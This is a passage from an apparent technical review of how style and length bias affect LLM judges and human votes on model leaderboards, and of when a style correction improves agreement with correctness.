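In 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the same change made a difference of only 7 points. Remeli and Hardt describe the effect as having disappeared, since the judge now had a correct answer to go by. However, their interval runs from −6 to 21 points, which rules out an effect near 52 points but leaves a moderate one possible.

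Echo complicates a correction for length because it makes answers longer. If the judge dislikes repetition, the regression will estimate a lower length coefficient, possibly a negative one, even if the judge likes detailed explanations. Removing the estimated length effect then gives models back points they lost for echo. Because echo was associated with wrong answers here, this would tend to favour the less accurate models. The corrected rankings barely changed, so any such bias must have been small, but a feature that looks like style can still carry information about quality.

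### How far the result reaches

Because the prompt was about correctness, the study provides less evidence about ordinary preference scores. A judge prompted to look for the correct answer may be less influenced by headings, so its choices may need less style correction. The study shows that judges can recover an accuracy ranking when asked for one, but not that their general preferences would produce the same ranking.

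The wide range of models also made the task easier. The initial list included Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside GPT-3.5 Turbo and several models with four billion parameters or fewer. On SimpleQA, the three most accurate models scored between 44.6% and 53.8%, and the three least accurate between 4.4% and 10.9%. People who consult a leaderboard are usually comparing models much closer in ability. None of the models tested dates from 2026.

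Leaving out closely matched models had spread the pool out further. When Remeli and Hardt restored them on GSM8K, the benchmark that had lost the most models, tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. This shows that close models don't spoil the ranking as a whole, but it can't show that the judge can order them, because close pairs are rare among the 820 pairs in a pool of 41 models. Suppose 24 pairs were close and the judge ordered them by coin toss, while tau for the other 796 stayed at 0.85. The overall tau would still be 796 × 0.85 / 820, or 0.83.

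Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that they did not test any model optimised for the judge's approval instead of for the task. Developers do train models on preferences, and an earlier study of such training came to a much less favourable conclusion.

### An earlier study that found the opposite

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues compared Arena-Hard with benchmarks that have reference answers. They reported that judges' preferences did not track measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following.

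Across eight leading models of the time, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of benchmarks with checkable answers. Scores from Chatbot Arena's human votes did better, at 0.65 and 0.68 respectively, while LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. The Arena-Hard correlations look far worse than Remeli and Hardt's, but correlations based on eight models are very imprecise. By the usual formula, the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9.

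Their evidence from training is more informative. Feuer and colleagues took versions of Llama-3-8B that had been trained on example conversations to follow instructions, and trained them further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows the results for three sets of example conversations. The three middle columns show average accuracies on 19 existing benchmarks, and the last shows the win rate on Arena-Hard.

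| Example conversations | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's score rose in all three cases and more than doubled in two, while knowledge fell each time. Safety improved a lot with Magpie and a little in the other two cases, and the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. The preference scores were therefore related to some of the other measures, but the rise on Arena-Hard was not a sign of greater knowledge. The training may have taught the models to write in a way that judges like. It may also have made the answers more useful in ways that the 19 benchmarks don't measure.

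Feuer and colleagues asked the judges to rate correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict, to find out what influenced that verdict. Across four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This suggests that style decided the verdict, but each judge gave all its ratings in the same reply, so strong content could also have raised the style rating.

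A model trained to rate different qualities separately may still not judge them separately. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which gives an answer separate scores for correctness and verbosity. In mathematics and code, its correctness scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

Altering the answers gives more direct evidence. Feuer and colleagues made four kinds of changes to the responses of the Magpie model after its further training, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

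| Change to every response | Fall in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The penalties for a false statement and for sarcasm aren't quite comparable, though a judge meant to reward correctness should presumably penalise the false statement more. In the printed example, the only error in a long plan for a chatbot is one line that recommends storing data inconsistently, whereas the sarcasm runs through the whole response. The judge's instructions also explicitly called for a friendly tone. The shortened version loses explanations and practical tips, so part of its penalty may be for missing content.

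The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| | Remeli and Hardt | Feuer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | Which answer is more likely to be correct | Which response is better overall |
| Prompts | Benchmark questions with one right answer | Mostly open-ended requests from Chatbot Arena |
| Models | Many developers, very different abilities | Mostly versions of one small model with different training |
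| Measure of quality | Accuracy on the same questions | Scores on other benchmarks |

The last row matters most for validating a style correction. In Remeli and Hardt's study, a disagreement between the rankings means that the judge favoured less accurate answers to the questions at hand. In Feuer and colleagues' study, it may mean only that a model is good at planning a chatbot and bad at competition mathematics, and no style correction could or should remove that disagreement.

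The choice of models probably explains much of the rest. The versions of Llama-3-8B trained on the three sets of conversations were within about four points of each other in knowledge, but their Arena-Hard scores ranged from 4 to 41. Correctness can't separate models that know nearly the same things, so the judge's choices depend on their other differences, as in the lower row of the invented example. The two results are therefore compatible. Measuring how much the instructions contribute would require showing Remeli and Hardt's answer pairs to the same judges again and asking which response they prefer.

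### When the wrong answer looks better

Rankings average over thousands of choices, whereas *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a common benchmark, tests judges on single pairs. It uses 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, which keeps their style similar, so the agreement rate mostly measures whether a judge can recognise a correct solution without stylistic clues.

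Each judge sees a pair in both orders and gets credit only if it favours the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That is a little harsh, since a judge that tossed a coin each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. With Arena-Hard's prompt, which has the judge write its own solution first, the score rose to 56.6%. Feuer and colleagues used a version of that prompt but told judges not to write their own answers, which may have made factual errors harder to catch.

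Reasoning models did much better. On the same Arena-Hard prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1% and o3-mini, at its highest setting, scored 80.9%, compared with 64.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models usually judged about as well as they solved the problems themselves, but the gap varied by subject. GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly, while in coding it solved 74% of the problems and judged 60% of the pairs correctly. Tan and colleagues concluded that errors in mathematics are easier to spot than errors in code.

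The pairs are harder to judge for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge on the original set but 44.8% on a second set that Tan and colleagues built from its own answers. An anchor set whose answers all come from one model can therefore make that model look like an unusually poor judge.

RM-Bench varies the style of the answers, which JudgeBench does not. Liu and colleagues took correct and incorrect answers by GPT-4o in chat, safety, mathematics and code, and produced a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version of each. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Most of the reward models tested score each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't affect their scores. Some of the 2024 results show that style can matter a lot.

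| | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Choosing by elaborateness alone | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Skywork's model had the best average of the nearly 40 models tested. But when the wrong answer was more elaborate, it picked the correct one less than half the time overall, and in only 28.4% of mathematics pairs and 30.7% of coding pairs. SOLAR, by contrast, did best when the correct answer was the plainer one.

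The equations from the worked example in the previous section turn these percentages into coefficients. For Skywork's model:

correct answer more elaborate: β + γ = ln(0.89/0.11) = 2.09

wrong answer more elaborate: β − γ = ln(0.466/0.534) = −0.14

This gives a correctness coefficient β of 0.98 and a style coefficient γ of 1.11, so elaborateness counted slightly more than correctness. If the two effects add up, the model should be right in 73% of same-style pairs, close to the observed 74.7%. For SOLAR, γ is −0.26, so a correction that assumed it preferred long answers would make its choices worse.

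These coefficients may overstate the effect of style alone. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the longer ones, and a summary of a mathematical solution can leave out steps that a reader needs to check it. When steps are missing, a preference for the detailed wrong answer is partly a preference for an answer that includes the working.

The latest scores are much higher. *Skill-RM* (2026), which describes a method for judging answers with a language model, reports that a newer Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 92.8% on RM-Bench. The 2024 version averaged 70.1%. If the average still gives equal weight to the three columns above, the new model must choose correctly in at least 78.4% of the pairs in which the wrong answer is more elaborate, because its three scores total 278.4 and the other two can contribute at most 200. The Skill-RM method reaches 91.5% on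 RM-Bench with a Qwen3.5 model of 27 billion parameters. On JudgeBench, it scores 82.1% with that model and 85.2% with a larger one. Both benchmarks have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to work on these weaknesses, and the gains may be smaller on new pairs.

Judges that assess correctness well may still strongly prefer one style when correctness isn't at stake. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five general-purpose models the same content in Markdown and in plain prose and allowed them to declare a tie. The share of choices for Markdown minus the share for plain prose, which would be zero for a judge with no preference, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

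The same judges differed on length. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured padded answers, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44, while GPT-4o was neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. (These figures contradict a summary in the paper, which says all five preferred concise answers.) When the shorter answer was a truncated copy that lacked content, every judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

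Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, whereas every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because the sample is so small, but the gap is wide enough that a style coefficient estimated from human votes would probably be too small for most of these models.

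## Results when people cast the votes

Jung and colleagues graded mathematics answers from pairs of chatbots that people had voted on in LMArena between April and July 2025. When only one of the two chatbots was right, voters chose the correct answer 74% of the time.

### Votes on mathematics prompts

GPT-5.2 picked out 2,773 of the 8,035 mathematics prompts as having a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then each marked both chatbots' answers as right or wrong, and their marks matched on 2,143 prompts.

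| Correct answers in the pair | Share of pairs | What voters did |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | Chose the correct answer 74% of the time |
| Both | 67% | Named a winner 56% of the time |
| Neither | About 10% | Not reported |

When only one answer in a pair was correct, 74% of votes went to it. The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer, and the paper doesn't give the split. If there were ties, leaving them out would raise the 74%.

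Voters seem to have noticed many of the pairs in which both answers were right. They declined to name a winner in 44% of these pairs, compared with 27.5% of all votes in the dataset. When the prompt was a simple greeting, they declined only 21% of the time, even though the replies were often about equally good.

Even so, more than half of the votes that named a winner on the graded prompts came from pairs with two correct answers. In 100 graded pairs, the 67 with two correct answers produce about 37.5 such votes, while the 23 with one correct answer produce at most 23. So, as with model judges, a modest preference for one model's style can outweigh a small difference in accuracy.

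Suppose model A is right 81% of the time and model B 76%, and voters like B's presentation slightly more, so that B wins 55% of the time when both answers are correct and the voter names a winner. For simplicity, assume voters never declare a tie when only one answer is correct, and leave out pairs in which both are wrong.

| Out of 100 pairs | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A correct (14 pairs) | 10.4 | 3.6 |
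| Only B correct (9 pairs) | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Both correct, voter names a winner (37.5 pairs) | 16.9 | 20.6 |
| Total | 29.6 | 30.9 |

B ranks above A even though A is more accurate. Whether a style correction should reverse that order depends, as before, on whether B's presentation distracts voters or is part of its quality.

Jung and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of 0.71 between correctness and preference, presumably between the models' accuracies and their success with voters, though they don't say exactly. The dataset covers 53 models, so the 4,286 graded answers average about 81 per model. At the average accuracy of 79%, the 95% interval for each model's accuracy is about ±9 percentage points. Many models must therefore be in the wrong order by chance, which lowers the correlation. Remeli and Hardt found Spearman correlations above 0.9 for a model judge, but with many more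 comparisons per model, so the lower correlation here doesn't show that human voters rank models less accurately than a model judge does.

The same uncertainty applies to individual models. Voters ranked MiniMax-M1 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it was fourth by accuracy. Jung and colleagues attribute its success to concise answers with clear structure and derivations. They may be right, but accuracy was measured on so few answers that MiniMax-M1 could also be the most accurate model in mathematics.

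### What voters rewarded in correct answers

To find out what decided the votes between correct answers, Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read samples of answers and list recurring traits. They merged the lists into six traits: conciseness, elaboration, rich structure, step-by-step derivation, careful handling of assumptions, and interaction with the user. GPT-5.2 then compared the answers in each pair and recorded which had each trait. The most common traits among the winning answers were conciseness (50%), elaboration (48%) and rich structure (39%).

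Because the shares for conciseness and elaboration are nearly equal, a small length coefficient doesn't mean that voters ignore length. If one voter picks the short answer because it gets to the point, and another picks the long one because it explains more, their votes push the coefficient in opposite directions. It may come out near zero even though length decided both votes. The length correction would then change little, which is reasonable for an overall ranking because neither short nor long answers give a model an advantage on average.

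The paper gives no corresponding percentages for losing answers, so the 50% doesn't show that conciseness helps. Among all the mathematics answers GPT-5.2 labelled, 2,256 were concise and 2,259 elaborate, which suggests neither trait did much better than the other.

Jung and colleagues also used Jaccard similarity to measure how alike the two answers in each pair were in style. They divided the number of traits that both answers had by the number that at least one had. For example, a concise, structured answer and an elaborate, structured one share one trait out of three, so their similarity is 0.33. The average similarity was 0.3 for pairs of correct answers in which voters named a winner, and 0.5 for answers paired at random.

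The results suggest that voters picked these winners because one answer stood out in style. However, GPT-5.2 labelled the answers side by side, which may have led it to give them contrasting labels. Random pairing would remove that contrast. Comparing these pairs with pairs of correct answers that voters declared tied would be more informative.

On a personal blog, Liu (2026) fitted a regression to about 98,000 votes from the same dataset to predict the winner from style alone. It used eleven features, including word count, bold text and flattery. Given a random win and a random loss, the regression ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For models with similar overall win rates, this fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count dropped from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent effect of length therefore seems to come from stronger models writing longer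 answers. Liu did not grade the answers, so even the 58.5% may partly reflect correctness.

### How the grading affects the 74%

The 74% figure may be too high for checkable mathematics prompts as a whole. Jung and colleagues used two graders because a model can grade wrongly, but neither grader had a reference answer, so both may have accepted the same wrong derivation. If the other chatbot solved the problem, the pair then counts as having two correct answers and is excluded from the calculation, which leaves out the voter's mistake if the wrong derivation misled the voter too. The calculation also excludes the 630 prompts on which the graders disagreed, and these were probably harder for voters too.

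Random grading mistakes would have the opposite effect. If they reversed 5% of the labels on discriminative pairs, a true agreement rate of 77% would appear as 74%.

### Programmers' preferences in 2023

Code is often harder than a short calculation to judge by reading. In two early studies of ChatGPT, programmers compared its answers with human answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

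Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. They then asked 12 programmers to rate and compare a sample of the answers. The programmers failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, although each had tried out code from at least one answer. They preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's in 65% of comparisons. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was incorrect 77% of the time. The 77% is not the share of wrong answers that fooled them, because it leaves out the wrong answers they rejected.

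In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (Kabir, Hassan and colleagues, 2023), thirty Java developers each compared ten pairs of answers without knowing the source. They chose ChatGPT's answer in 203 of 300 comparisons. Their choices correlated at 0.73 with how informative they found the answers and 0.70 with how readable, but only 0.26 with whether they thought ChatGPT's answer was correct.

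The developers may still have cared about correctness, but it rarely gave them a reason to choose, because they rated ChatGPT's answer as correct in 231 of the 300 cases and incorrect in only 29. The questions also differed in form, since the developers compared the two answers for readability, informativeness and overall preference but judged the correctness of each answer separately. Their correctness ratings were opinions, not test results.

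The choice of questions may explain why the two studies disagree. The set of 517 included unpopular and very recent questions, on which ChatGPT often made mistakes. The developers' questions came from discussions that Java projects had cited, and the researchers considered none of the answers to those questions fundamentally wrong. When both answers are usable, people can reasonably choose the one that is easier to read.

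### Letting voters run the code

In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a voting site that runs the two programs being compared before asking for a vote, so voters don't have to work out from the text what the programs do. Voters can click through the resulting web page or game, edit the code and run it again. The site recorded more than 14,000 conversations over five months. After dropping conversations that had fewer than two rounds or in which no code ran, the researchers kept 4,731 votes on ten models.

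Fifteen language-model judges then predicted these votes, once from the conversation and code alone and once with the results of running the code, such as error logs and screenshots. The judges could answer A, B or tie, so uniform guessing would be right a third of the time. With the results, GPT-4o's agreement with the voters rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. Thirteen of the 15 judges improved. The other two, both InternVL3 models, got worse, and one of them fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

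Model judges therefore agreed more with human voters when they saw the results of running the code, which suggests that voters paid attention to what the programs did. This doesn't show that running the code made voters more likely to choose a correct program. All 4,731 votes came from conversations in which code ran, so the comparison includes no voters who had only read it. The programs also weren't tested for correctness in this comparison, and for many requests, such as a travel website or a game, no test suite could settle which program is better.

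One could measure how running code affects people's votes by using pairs of programs in which exactly one passes a hidden test suite. One group would run the programs before voting, and another would only read them. The effect would be the difference in how often the two groups' votes agree with the tests. One could also check whether the style coefficient is smaller in the group that runs the code, because people who can see a program fail have less need to judge it by its explanation.

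### Passing tests and winning votes

In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared test results with Arena's coding scores, which are based on more than 800,000 votes. They used a program to check each model's pass rate, which is the share of programming problems for which its code passed the tests on the first attempt. They also used a program to check how often the model followed an added instruction about the code, such as keeping every line under 79 characters or using a particular documentation format.

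They combined the two measures into one score:

combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × pass rate

For example, on practical programming tasks, Claude 4 Opus followed 88.8% of the instructions and had a pass rate of 51.1%, which gives a combined score of 66.1 when α = 0.4. This value of α gave the highest Pearson correlation with Arena's scores on these tasks, while α = 0.7 gave the highest Spearman correlation. With the best α, the combined score can never correlate less well than either measure alone, since α can be 0 or 1, but Zhong and colleagues report that it correlated better by a clear margin.

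On the practical tasks, instruction following alone had a Spearman correlation with Arena's scores more than 0.1 higher than pass rate alone. On problems from programming contests, pass rate had the higher correlation. Zhong and colleagues conclude that users value instruction following more in everyday programming and correctness more in contests. But they used the same Arena scores in both comparisons and changed only the benchmark, so the difference can't show that people vote differently on the two kinds of task.

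A simpler explanation is that the practical tasks don't separate the models well. The pass rates of seven leading models ranged only from 46.5% to 52.3% on those tasks, but from 63.6% to 85.3% on the contest problems. Pass rates this close can't predict much about the order of the models, whatever voters care about.

Voters can also have a good reason to reject a program that passes its tests, for example if it uses recursion when the user asked for a loop.

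### Why voters choose wrong answers

A voter may choose a wrong answer because they can't check it, because they don't check it, or because they value something else more.

Voters sometimes lack the knowledge or tools to check an answer. In the study by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, programmers often missed errors they could have found only by running the code or reading long documentation. Six of the 12 programmers blamed a lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relation between expertise and missed errors, though such a small study could easily fail to detect one. Seven programmers said the wrong answers had convinced them because the explanations were logical, thorough and easy to read.

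Jung and colleagues noticed that voters also made mistakes on discounts, taxes and square roots, which anyone can check with a calculator. Arena's voters are unpaid and lose nothing by voting for a wrong answer, so many of them may judge by a quick reading.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that people who read quickly favour answers that sound confident. They had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. One group of paid annotators marked errors, and a separate group rated overall quality. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

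The annotators reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The annotators thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. These results exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when the models had to sound cautious. The researchers' marks are not a perfect standard, but the researchers put more effort into checking than the annotators did.

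First impressions may influence judgements of fact in other ways too. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer that the model had written for a different request. Annotators marked these answers as having more factual errors, although the mismatch made the facts no less true and they had been instructed to judge facts independently of the request.

Arena's style correction has no term for an assertive tone. If confident answers tend to be longer, the length coefficient will include part of the effect of confidence, and the correction will penalise long, cautious answers.

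Voters may also see an error and prefer the answer anyway, for example because it explains the right method and makes only one arithmetic mistake. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered overall quality ratings much less than refusals did. However, one group of people rated the answers and another marked the errors, so the raters may not have noticed the errors. Ten of the 12 programmers in the Stack Overflow study named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, which suggests that when they chose wrong answers, it was mostly because they didn't notice the errors.

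Asking people after they vote whether each answer is correct can separate these reasons. Someone who prefers an answer they mark as wrong values something other than correctness. Someone who marks a wrong answer as right has missed the error, and giving similar voters a calculator or a way to run the code would show whether they lacked the means to check. A style correction can reduce the effect of length or formatting on the scores, but it can't supply knowledge that voters lacked.

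### Agreement before and after a correction

None of these studies corrects human votes on graded prompts for length or style and then compares how well the raw and corrected scores agree with correctness. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether corrected scores track quality better than raw ones. Without it, the evidence from human votes does not settle the question.

Zhong and colleagues come closest to testing whether style control makes preference scores follow correctness more closely. They used Arena's default coding scores and report that their conclusions also held with style control turned off. But their main conclusion is that a mixture of pass rate and instruction following predicts the scores best, which could hold for both versions of the scores even if one follows correctness more closely. They also took pass rates from benchmark problems, while people voted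 on answers to their own prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether voters preferred correct answers.

An evaluator could test style correction directly on the 2,143 votes that Jung and colleagues graded, because LMArena published the answers along with the token and formatting counts needed for style control. The evaluator could fit raw and corrected scores to these votes and compare both with the models' accuracies. A second regression could include both style and correctness, as in the earlier worked example, to estimate how much of the style coefficient comes from styled answers being right more often.

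With about 81 answers per model, the test could detect only a large improvement in the ranking. Halving the uncertainty in each model's accuracy, from ±9 to about ±4.5 percentage points, would take four times as many graded prompts, or nearly 8,600. The dataset has fewer mathematics prompts than that, so the test would need votes from other periods or from other checkable tasks, such as code.

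## Deciding whether to apply the correction

Comparing raw and corrected scores on an anchor set shows whether the correction increases, decreases or doesn't change agreement with correctness. If the evaluator has also shown voters or judges restyled copies of the same answers, their choices between the copies show whether the correction's style coefficient is too large or too small.

| Result | Likely reason | What to do |
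|---|---|---|
| Agreement clearly rises | Style was mostly a distraction on these tasks | Apply the correction to tasks of this kind |
| Agreement stays the same, with a narrow interval | Style has little effect on the ranking | Keep the raw score |
| Agreement seems the same, with a wide interval | There are too few pairs to tell | Grade more pairs first |
| Agreement clearly falls | The correction removes quality along with style | Leave it off, or test a smaller coefficient |
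| Coefficient is larger than for restyled copies | Styled answers also tend to have better content | Use the smaller coefficient and test again |
| Coefficient is smaller than for restyled copies | Styled answers tend to have worse content, which hides part of the preference | Use the larger coefficient and test again |

If the correction doesn't change the ranking, that is a reason to use the raw score, because an unnecessary correction can do harm. When Xu and colleagues simulated a judge with no bias, its raw choices identified 86% of the best answers, and the corrected scores identified 79%. The loss would probably be smaller on a leaderboard with thousands of votes per model, where the coefficient can be estimated more precisely.

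A rise in agreement doesn't prove that the coefficient is right, because a correction that is too large may still be better than none.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how a length coefficient can be too large. Six judges scored answers against lists of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher because they met more of the criteria (median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74). But one model's answers averaged about 230 characters and another's about 520, and their average scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868). A length correction estimated from those answers would have penalised the wordier model even though it had no scoring advantage.

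### A gate with a few trusted labels

Xu and colleagues propose a rule called the trusted-anchor gate. The evaluator collects a small number of answer pairs with trusted labels and applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the labels at least as well as the raw scores do. Each decision covers one judge, one style feature and one kind of task.

The test of the gate used 100 random sets of labelled pairs for each of 60 pools of answers, giving 6,000 decisions for each set size. The correction helped in suitable pools, where elaboration was a distraction, while in unsuitable pools elaboration was associated with quality.

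| Labelled pairs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction turned on in suitable pools | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Correction wrongly turned on, out of 6,000 decisions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best answers identified in suitable pools | 67% | 70% | 73% | 76% | 74% |

With ten or more labelled pairs, the gate never applied a harmful correction. The true error rate could still be as high as 6%, the upper end of the 95% interval for zero errors in 60 pools. The interval is based on pools rather than individual decisions because the 100 decisions about each pool are not independent.

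Even with 40 labelled pairs, the cautious gate left the correction off in 41% of the pools where it would have helped. The biased judges' raw choices identified 61% of the best answers on average, and correcting every time would have raised this to 85%. Using the gate raised it to 76%, a little over 60% of the gain from always correcting.

The rule as stated is too lenient to have produced these results. Suppose a correction reverses the judge's preference in one pair out of five. A random set of five pairs then has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of containing no reversed pair. In that case, the raw and corrected scores would agree with the labels equally well, and the rule would turn the correction on. Wrong decisions would have been common with five labels, but there were only two in 6,000. The experiments presumably required the corrected scores to agree with the labels better than the raw scores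 did, and anyone who uses the gate should do the same.

Only pairs on which the raw and corrected scores disagree can show which score is better, so it makes sense to grade those first. For a leaderboard, the evaluator can instead compare the raw and corrected rankings with the models' accuracies. The evaluator applies the correction only if it raises Kendall's tau and the resampling interval for the difference lies entirely above zero.

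Xu and colleagues suggest that the labels could come from a few human comparisons or a strong judge. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons for one pool. If 100 similar pools share one decision, the labels add only about 10% to the cost. But a strong judge may also favor long answers, and then the gate would reject a correction that both judges' scores need. Labels from checkable tasks avoid this problem.

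### Where correction helped and where it did harm

Correction sometimes helped a great deal on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs with human labels. Some of its subsets are adversarial, meaning that the worse answer is superficially attractive. In one of these, Neighbor, the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs, but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred it in 40%. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the labels from 58% to 86%. In Manual, another adversarial subset, agreement rose from 63% to 80%. Agreement hardly changed in the Natural subset (94% before and 93% after), where the judge preferred the longer answer about as often as the human labelers did.

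Xu and colleagues used the labels to fit this correction and tested it on held-out pairs. Their result therefore shows how well a correction can work with labels, but not how well a regression on unlabelled choices would work. The 86% is also less impressive than it looks, because always picking the shorter answer in the Neighbor pairs would be right about 87% of the time.

An unbalanced anchor set can make an excessive correction look good. In an invented example, a correction raises a judge's agreement rate from 50% to 90% when the shorter answer is correct, but lowers it from 95% to 70% when the longer one is.

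| Share of pairs in which the shorter answer is correct | Raw agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 56% | 87% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 80% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 76% |

The same correction looks excellent in the first row and harmful in the last. Reporting the two kinds of pairs separately reveals the problem. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that compare answers about images, measures length bias as accuracy when the longer answer is right minus accuracy when the shorter one is right. In the invented example, the correction moves this measure from +45 points to −20, replacing a preference for long answers with a weaker preference for short ones. The mix of pairs mattered in that study too. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but they barely beat chance when it was wrong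 in 50%.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tests that are unbalanced in this way. A language model added fabricated citations, confident phrasing or professional formatting to wrong answers, while the correct answers stayed plain or were made hesitant. Warning the judge about authority cues such as citations raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and the smaller Gemma 4 26B's from 51.0% to 74.8%. But a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%, so the test can't show whether the warning also made judges distrust genuine citations.

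*One Bias After Another* (2026) has a more balanced design. For school mathematics problems, it uses incorrect answers, concise correct answers, and verbose versions of the correct answers that average 477 words. The paper cites an earlier finding that length corrections often overcorrect. A correction that does so should perform worse when the correct answer is the verbose one.

On two other datasets, correcting for length made the scores worse at identifying the best responses. SummEval contains machine-written summaries with human quality ratings, and longer summaries tended to have higher ratings. Across 20 articles, the scores identified 52% of the best summaries before correction and 43% after. Nectar has seven answers per prompt, ranked by GPT-4. The scores identified 58% of the top two answers before correction and 52% after.

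Neither result proves that the correction removed real quality. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-4 itself rewards detail, so some of the disagreement on Nectar may come from the correction removing a bias that remained in the reference ranking. The people who rated the summaries may also have preferred longer ones. A fall in agreement with a grader that checks only the final result would be harder to attribute to the grader's bias.

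In simulations, the correction became less useful as the correlation between elaboration and quality increased, and eventually it did harm. The correlation at which harm began ranged from 0.22, with a true style coefficient of 0.5, to 0.60, with a coefficient of 3. A strongly biased judge can therefore benefit from correction even if longer answers are often better. No single threshold works in all cases, and estimating the correlation requires trusted labels.

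### Which judges need correcting

Xu and colleagues used their pools of true and false statements about the Moon to test the correction on 15 judges. Each pool has five fully correct answers, and the table shows the average share of these that the scores identified. It leaves out DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the judge that showed hardly any knowledge of the Moon.

| Judge | Pools | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
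| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 56% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 80% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 93% | 87% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1–3 each | 100% | 100% |

The large gains were all among cheaper judges, although only Llama and Qwen had enough pools for a statistical test to confirm the gains. Claude Haiku slightly preferred terse answers, and the correction made its results slightly worse. The seven strongest judges had found every correct answer without the correction, so it could not improve their results. They may still be biased, but any bias was too weak to matter on easy facts about the Moon.

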